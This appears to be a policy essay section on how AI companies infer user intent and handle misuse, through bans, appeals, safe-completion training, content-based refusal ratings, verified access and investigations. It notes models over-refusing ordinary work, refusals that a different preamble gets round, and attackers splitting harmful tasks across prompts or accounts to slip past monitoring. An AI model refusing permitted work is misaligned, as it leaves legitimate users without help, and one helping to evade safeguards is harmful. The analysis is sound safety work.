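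Banned users can struggle to get anybody to look at such evidence. In 2025, BBC News reported on people whom Meta had banned from Instagram for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. Their appeals had failed, but Meta restored the accounts after the BBC contacted its press office. A failed appeal is therefore poor evidence that a ban was right, although we can't infer from these cases how often AI companies misjudge intent, because the bans concerned content on a social network.

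### What appeals leave out

OpenAI lets users appeal against bans, but its transparency page gives no figures for bans, appeals or successful appeals. Anthropic publishes counts of all three. A company's true error rate could be many times higher than the share of bans it overturns.

Suppose a company bans 100,000 accounts, 10,000 of them by mistake. Twenty percent of the innocent users appeal, as do 2% of the guilty ones. The appeals team restores the accounts of 40% of the innocent users who appeal and, by mistake, 5% of the guilty users who appeal.

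| | Wrongly banned | Rightly banned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Appealed | 2,000 | 1,800 | 3,800 |
| Restored | 800 | 90 | 890 |

The company overturns 0.9% of its bans, while the true error rate is 10%. It overturns the ban in 23% of appeals, but that figure is no better an estimate of the error rate, because the people who appeal aren't typical of those it bans.

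Many innocent users won't appeal because they can open another account or switch to a rival assistant. Others may not know what they supposedly did, or may not want to discuss an embarrassing conversation with a stranger. Those who do appeal often can't prove much, and a second reviewer who reads the same chat may repeat the first one's mistake.

Appeals also cover only the decisions that users know about. Someone who gets a vaguer answer because a classifier flagged them has nothing to appeal against. A successful appeal against a ban also doesn't undo a report to the police. To measure its error rate, a company would have to randomly sample all its decisions and look for new evidence about each one.

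### Making accusations easier

People are usually reluctant to call someone a liar, partly because a false accusation harms both the accuser and the accused. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), Alicia von Schenk and colleagues tested whether an algorithm changes this. They collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans and trained a program to tell them apart. It classified about two-thirds of them correctly, more than people did. Other participants then read a statement and decided whether to accuse its writer of lying.

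Without the lie-detection program, people made accusations only about a fifth of the time, although half the statements were false. When participants could ask for the program's verdict, only about a third did. Those who asked nearly always made an accusation when the program labeled the statement a lie, and they followed such verdicts more readily than people who received them without asking. They weren't unusually accusatory to begin with, so the program seems to have given them a justification for accusing someone.

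This seems to contradict the finding by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues that people tend to resist a program's accusations. The results may differ because those participants had no choice about seeing the verdicts. A company that buys a classifier and builds a review team around it has chosen to see the verdicts, so its staff may behave more like the people who chose to use the program. That is an extrapolation from an online experiment with small stakes.

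The additional accusations did some good here. When half the statements are lies, people who accuse only a fifth of the time miss most of the liars, and the program helped correct that. Where lies are rare, the same willingness to follow the program would mostly hurt honest people.

An accused person's reaction can seem to confirm the accusation. In *Anger Damns the Innocent* (2021), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found that people, including fraud investigators and auditors, treat an angry response to an accusation as a sign of guilt. But in their research, people who had been falsely accused were angrier than those who had been correctly accused. Observers thought suspects who stayed silent were at least as guilty as angry ones.

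A user who writes a furious appeal against a ban may therefore hurt her chances, even though her anger is, if anything, weak evidence of innocence. The studies measured reactions to accusations of particular acts, such as cheating on a task. A ban for "violent activity" may feel different, especially if the user doesn't know which message caused it. Companies could reduce the problem by telling appeal reviewers to ignore an appeal's tone and consider only its facts.

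### Notice, reasons and appeal in law

Users in the European Union have more rights than users in the United States when a company acts against them, though it isn't always clear that these rights cover chatbot users.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for its users must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it suspends or closes an account for illegal content or for breaking its terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, whether automation was used, and how the user can challenge the decision. Online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, must also give users six months to file a free internal appeal, and may not decide the appeal by automated means alone. A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body, whose decision isn't binding.

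Lawmakers wrote these rules with social networks and marketplaces in mind. The rules on appeals may not cover a private chat, because it isn't published to anyone. The duty to give reasons depends on whether an assistant counts as a hosting service. OpenAI publishes yearly reports under the Act, but that doesn't settle which duties apply to an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where the law allows such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has agreed, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Losing a chatbot account could be significant enough if a business depends on it, though losing a free account may not be.

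A company can't escape the rule on automated decisions by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the software suggests. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic in several of Uber's decisions to remove drivers from its app over suspected fraud. The EU's Court of Justice ruled the same year that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By analogy, a misuse score might count as one if reviewers nearly always follow it, though neither court was considering a chatbot.

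The EU's AI Act also prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A classifier that flags a stated plan to kill someone probably isn't covered, but one that infers from a user's general manner and history that they are dangerous is more likely to be.

In the United States, no general law requires a private company to give a banned user notice, reasons, an appeal or a human reviewer. The constitutional right to due process restrains only the government, and federal law protects companies that in good faith restrict material they consider objectionable. Users mostly depend on whatever the company's terms promise. No federal statute protects customers flagged by a text classifier the way one protects employees whose bosses demand a polygraph test.

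EU and US law also differ on reports to the police. The Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. Suspicion is a lower standard than the "imminent and credible" risk that OpenAI uses. US law allows, but doesn't oblige, a provider to disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires it.

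Neither rule gives the user a chance to respond before the report goes out, because a warning could help a real attacker. An innocent person may learn of a referral only when officers come to the door, and then has to correct the mistake with the police instead of with the company that made it.

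## Reducing harm without reading intent

Many of these mistakes start when a company decides what a stranger intends, which most requests don't require. The company can instead limit what the assistant tells all users, look for evidence outside the chat, or choose a response mild enough that a mistake does little damage.

| Approach | What the company must know about the user | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
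| Judge the answer | Nothing, unless the user states a harmful aim | Vague answers can still be dangerous |
| Judge the request's content and stakes | Nothing | Attackers can split a task into harmless-looking parts |
| Set one policy for everyone who might send the message | Roughly what mix of people send it | Experts get no more than anyone else |
| Verify the user | Identity, employer and type of work | Some criminals get in and some professionals are left out |
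| Investigate conduct | What linked accounts and websites have done | It is slow, and a lone user may leave no trace |

### Judging the answer

OpenAI's older models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues described a replacement called safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It works roughly like this:

1. A reasoning model reads a prompt together with OpenAI's written policy on the topic. It then answers fully, gives high-level guidance without usable detail, or declines and suggests an alternative.
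2. Another model discards answers that break the policy, and the model in training learns to imitate the rest.
3. The model in training then writes its own answers. Each gets a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for safety, and the reward is helpfulness × safety.

Suppose someone asks how thieves get into modern cars. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
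|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Overview with usable detail on one method | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Overview, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The safety score in this calculation depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, not on an estimate of what the user intends. OpenAI's policy makes one exception. If a user clearly states a harmful aim, such as blowing up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to others.

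Yuan and colleagues tested the method on the roughly 9,000 ChatGPT prompts they had sorted by apparent intent, using four answers to each prompt. They compared two experimental models that differed only in safety training, and GPT-5 with the older o3.

| | Benign prompts | Dual-use prompts | Malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental models: safety | Similar | Better | Similar |
| Experimental models: helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Slightly better | Slightly better | Better by more than 1 point |
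| GPT-5 against o3: safety | Better | Better by 9 percentage points | Better by 10 percentage points |
| GPT-5 against o3: helpfulness of safe answers | Better | Better | Better |

The experimental pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. Safety improved on dual-use prompts, where guessing at intent works worst. The gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts does not necessarily mean that the model gave more harmful help. A flat refusal scores 1 on the scale and safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point by replacing a refusal with a warning.

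Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy agreed with the automated grades. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the experimental safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model 30% of the time. GPT-5's unsafe answers were also milder than o3's. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

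High-level guidance is not reliably safe, because an answer without steps can still reveal a weak point. In *OpenSafeIntent*, high-level answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe about three times as often as answers that turned the request into a safer task, and slightly more often than direct answers (58% against 52%). These comparisons may be skewed, because the models determined which kind of answer each prompt got and may have given high-level answers to the riskiest prompts.

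For the question about getting into an online account, a high-level answer might describe which parts of a login attackers usually target. A reframed answer would explain how to use the provider's recovery process and what proof of ownership to gather. That gives the owner what he needs. A thief who follows the same instructions will have to prove ownership to the provider, which can check the claim.

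Reframing doesn't have to make answers much less useful. In *OpenSafeIntent*, when a model safely answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a task, the dual-use answer was only 0.04 less helpful on a 0-to-1 scale.

### Judging the request's content and stakes

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose deciding which requests to refuse by rating their technical content and ignoring the purpose the user gives. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company. They rate each request on five dimensions, with four or five levels each.

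One of their examples is a request for an assistant to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, download them, and then erase the activity logs.

| Dimension | What it measures | Rating for this request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the assistant would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Moderate |
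| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Limited |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Low |

Three leading models refused this request with one preamble and carried it out with another. Linder and colleagues argue that the decision shouldn't depend on the preamble, because the actions are identical.

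A stated harmful purpose deserves more weight than an innocent explanation. An attacker gains by claiming to be an auditor, so that claim is weak evidence of good intent. Hardly anyone gains by falsely telling an assistant that they plan a theft. A sensible rule would therefore base the most an unverified user can get on what they ask for, and reduce it if they state a harmful aim.

The ratings can distinguish requests that look alike. Linder and colleagues compare two questions about making software start automatically, one for a Windows computer and one for a Cisco network device. Standard lists of attack techniques put both in the same category, but the experts rated the Windows request as less risky, easier and much more common among legitimate users.

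A company still has to turn the ratings into a policy, and a crude policy makes poor use of them. The strictest example policy in Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* allows answers only to requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. It would refuse the Windows question, because starting a program at login has no defensive benefit. The paper acknowledges that such a policy would probably block many legitimate requests.

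The framework relies on expert judgement, and experts sometimes disagree about the ratings. A company would also have to automate the ratings before using them on live traffic. The last dimension also reintroduces a guess about intent, because Linder and colleagues treat rarity as a weak sign of malice, which would put honest people with unusual jobs at a disadvantage.

A more serious problem is that attackers can split a harmful task into parts that may each look harmless, as in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. A company can reduce this risk by monitoring the whole conversation for the reply that would complete the task, as TurnGate does, but attackers can also spread the parts across accounts.

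### One policy for 1,000 senders

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) recommends that when Claude doesn't know a sender's purpose, it should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

Anthropic's example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most people who ask are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix and why. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for detailed instructions for making the gas. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can help with other tasks even if most senders mean harm, because they could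 do little harm with the answer.

The same exercise works for the 1,000 people who asked about getting into an online account, ten of whom were thieves. The values below are invented.

| Answer | Benefit to each innocent sender | Harm done through each thief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explain the provider's recovery process | 5 | 1 | 4,940 |
| Also explain ways around the login | 6 | 1,000 | −4,060 |

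The second answer is best for almost any mix of senders. Refusing would be better only if more than five in six senders were thieves, and explaining ways around the login would be better only if fewer than one in 1,000 were. A company can therefore choose correctly without knowing whether the true share of thieves is 0.5% or 50%.

The advantage of setting a policy is that it requires only a rough idea of how many users are malicious and what harm each could do, whereas a classifier has to identify them. The assistant also has no reason to accuse anyone. If it declines a request that is nearly always innocent, Anthropic wants it to acknowledge that the user is probably not malicious.

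The values are still guesses, and critics could reasonably dispute the 1,000. The mix of senders can also change. If one assistant explained ways around logins and its rivals didn't, thieves would switch to it, so a company should choose an answer that would still be best if many more of the senders were thieves.

A total also doesn't show how the policy affects each person. The security tester is one of the 990 innocent senders, and she may need the very information that the policy withholds. To give it to her safely, the company needs evidence beyond what she writes, because a thief could type the same thing.

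### Evidence from outside the chat

Lie detection improves when people have facts to check. Park and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked roughly 200 students to recall a lie they had discovered. Most had learned the truth from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often days or months later. Only about 2% had relied solely on how the liar spoke or behaved at the time. People remember the lies they caught, so the study can't measure how many they missed, but it suggests that most successful detection works differently from the laboratory task.

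Knowing the situation also helps people detect deception. In *Content in Context Improves Deception Detection Accuracy* (2010), Blair, Levine and Shaw gave some judges background facts to compare with what a speaker said. Those judges were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 57% for judges without the background.

When an interviewer reveals evidence can matter as much as having it. Suppose the police have found a burglary suspect's fingerprint on the victim's bathroom window. If they tell him at once, he can invent an explanation. If they first ask whether he has ever been near the house, a burglar will probably deny it, while an innocent window cleaner will probably mention his job. Psychologists call this way of holding back evidence the strategic use of evidence. Hartwig and colleagues (2006) trained some police trainees in the technique before they questioned suspects about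 a mock crime. The trained interviewers judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained interviewers.

These gains are much larger than any from training people to watch for cues, but they don't remove the base-rate problem. If 1% of people are lying and a method is right 85% of the time about both liars and honest people, only about 5% of the people it labels as liars are lying.

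An AI company can use the same principle without interrogating anyone. A tester who wants help attacking a website could prove she controls it by placing a code from the company on one of its pages. This would settle whether she has the right to test the site, though it wouldn't reveal her character.

Withholding evidence is harder to justify once a company has banned a user. To challenge the decision, the user needs to know what the company found, and EU law may require the company to tell them. If investigators want to ask an open question first, they should do so before the ban.

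### Verified access

Some companies now check who a user is before giving fuller answers. According to *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), OpenAI has two levels of access for security professionals. Daybreak Blue removes an outer layer of filters for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for riskier work, including testing whether an attack succeeds.

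OpenAI tested its models on a set of sensitive security requests:

| Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

Almost everything on this test therefore depends on who gets into Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue probably makes more difference to routine defensive work, which the test wasn't designed to measure. Poireault quotes a security specialist who says Blue closes a gap that had left staff at Hugging Face, an AI company, unable to use leading models while responding to an attack.

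Verification reduces harm by changing who gets access. Suppose 10,000 people want help with advanced attacks, and 100 of them are criminals. If the checks admit 80% of the professionals and 1% of the criminals, 7,920 professionals and one criminal get in. The share of criminals falls from one in 100 to one in 7,921, a far bigger change than any text classifier in the lie-detection research could produce. But the checks also exclude 1,980 honest professionals, and the one criminal who gets in can still use a very capable assistant.

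A verified identity doesn't prove good intentions. Robert Hanssen was a vetted FBI agent while he spied. OpenAI says in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, so it still needs to monitor what approved users do. Knowing who users are makes monitoring more useful, because the company knows whom to question and a banned user can't as easily return under another name.

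Verified access requires users to give up some privacy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and a bank-style "know your customer" check. Since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey held on a physical device, which protects the public from someone who steals an approved account. The identity checks tie a person's legal name to a record of sensitive questions, which could do serious damage if it leaked.

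The checks exclude people for reasons unrelated to their intentions. *Trusted Access for Cyber* says OpenAI considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security field, which seems likely to favour established firms over students and hobbyists. OpenAI's terms for the programme also require customers to cover certain legal costs if someone misuses their access, without the usual limits on liability. A large bank may accept that risk more easily than a two-person consultancy. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organisations, but without the number of rejected applicants, it is hard to know how many professionals the programme leaves out.

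Governments can narrow access further. In June 2026, OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 Sol to partners approved by the Trump administration, and Anthropic took two models offline after a directive barred foreign nationals from using them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Nationality is an especially poor substitute for evidence about a person. OpenAI later made Sol generally available, but in November it opened GPT-6 Cyber to only a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

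Biologists could benefit from similar programmes, given how often some models refuse ordinary protein-design work. Many have a university and a biosafety committee that can vouch for a project. But there is more reason to be strict in biology, because one wrongly admitted person could do far more harm. Companies should therefore approve particular projects instead of giving every verified biologist the same access.

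### Investigating what people do

A company can learn more by examining conduct across accounts and websites than by examining one conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators traced a group of ChatGPT accounts promoting an institute supposedly based in Israel.

The users wrote prompts in Russian, hid their location with VPNs, and told ChatGPT to remove signs that the writer was Russian. None of this proves much on its own, since many honest people use VPNs or want to sound like native speakers. But the investigators also found the finished posts on social media and traced them to the institute's website. Of the 36 articles they checked there, 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One piece on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

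The copied articles and false names are evidence of deception that anyone can check, so the investigators didn't have to infer it from tone. OpenAI also distinguishes between levels of confidence. It considers a Russian origin "very likely", but says it cannot determine how the operators were connected to several people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

The scam cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are supported by similar evidence. One network posed as at least six law firms. Investigators found no evidence that the firms had state bar licences, and their street addresses didn't seem to exist. In another case, users linked to a scam centre in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI still couldn't verify how much money the victims had lost, because its main evidence was what the scammers had typed.

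This method suits organised fraud and propaganda, which need websites, payments and an audience. It is much weaker against one person planning an attack at home. Investigations also take time, so some victims may lose money before a ban. Published cases are successes that the company chose to describe, so they don't show how often investigators linked the wrong accounts.

Investigators have to read private conversations, including those of people who turn out to be innocent. A company should therefore require a specific reason before opening an investigation, such as a victim's complaint or several accounts sending the same fraudulent message. It shouldn't search everyone's history for signs of bad character.

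### Matching the response to the evidence

The evidence needed for a clarifying question is much weaker than the evidence needed for a ban. A reasonable scale might look like this:

| What the company has | Response |
|---|---|
| A dual-use request with no other context | Give the safe part of the answer, or ask what the user needs |
| A request for prohibited content | Decline that content without accusing the user |
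| Repeated attempts to get the content by different routes | Limit help on that subject and have a person review the conversation |
| Account records or outside evidence of fraud | Suspend or ban the account, with reasons and an appeal |
| A credible threat to a particular person | Refer the case urgently, with the full exchange |

A clarifying question works best when an honest answer would change what help the user needs. If a user is locked out of an account, for example, the assistant can ask, "Do you still have the recovery phone?" The answer leads the owner to the right procedure, and the assistant doesn't have to decide whether to believe it. Asking "Is this your own account?" is less useful because a thief can easily lie.

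A company worried about a serious attack should investigate sooner, even if the evidence is weak. But high stakes don't make the evidence stronger, so they don't justify recording that the user is an attacker.

For the same reason, its records should keep "the text resembles misuse" separate from "this person intends harm". An entry about the account question might read:

- Text: asks for a way past a login; resembles account theft.
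- Purpose: unknown; the user says the account is theirs.
- Evidence outside the chat: none.
- Action: gave recovery advice and withheld ways around the login.

If the entry said only "attempted account theft", the next reviewer could mistake a guess for a finding. Three such entries would look like a history of crime, although they might all be guesses based on the same habit of speech. Developers might also train the next classifier on the entries, which would teach it to repeat the guess. Separate fields let a company correct one judgement without discarding the other. If the user later proves that the account is hers, the description of the text is still accurate.

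### What operators should publish

Outsiders can't judge a monitoring system from the number of accounts it bans. An operator should publish at least:

- the detection rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, with an explanation of how it established the truth
- the number of cases at each stage, from flags to bans and referrals, along with the results of appeals
- the results of checking random samples of conversations that the system didn't flag
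- the outcomes of police referrals, including those that found no danger and those with an unknown outcome
- error rates for different languages, countries, subjects and types of user.

The unflagged samples are the only way to find out what the system misses. Suppose a company handles a million conversations and flags 1,000, of which 300 contain prohibited requests. Reviewers then read 10,000 of the 50,000 conversations that scored just below the threshold, and 10,000 of the remaining 949,000.

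| Group | Conversations | Read by reviewers | Prohibited requests found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 100 |
| Everything else | 949,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 95 |

The system seems to have caught 300 of about 495 prohibited requests, or 61%. Without the audit, the company might have assumed it caught nearly all of them. But the last estimate depends on a single conversation, so chance alone could put the true number in that group anywhere from about two to 530, and the detection rate between about 32% and 75%. The company should publish the range as well as the estimate.

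This audit measures prohibited content, which reviewers can see, and the company shouldn't label the results as a measure of malicious intent. To learn about intent, the company would need outside evidence on a random sample of cases, such as what the police found after each referral. It will never have such evidence for most users, and the published figures should list their intent as "unknown".

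A company can break down its results by group without recording anyone's race or religion. Its staff can send the system matched prompts that differ only in dialect or stated identity, and compare how often it flags them. In real traffic, they can compare false alarm rates across languages and subjects to see whether biologists or people writing in Arabic get far more false alarms than the average user.

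A thief can't use an error rate of 0.05% to work out how to rephrase a question, though companies may object that publishing such figures would help attackers. Publishing the exact wording that triggers a flag probably would help them, and more detailed results, such as a high miss rate in one language, could reveal a weakness. A company could give the detailed results to an independent auditor first and publish them once it has fixed the problem.
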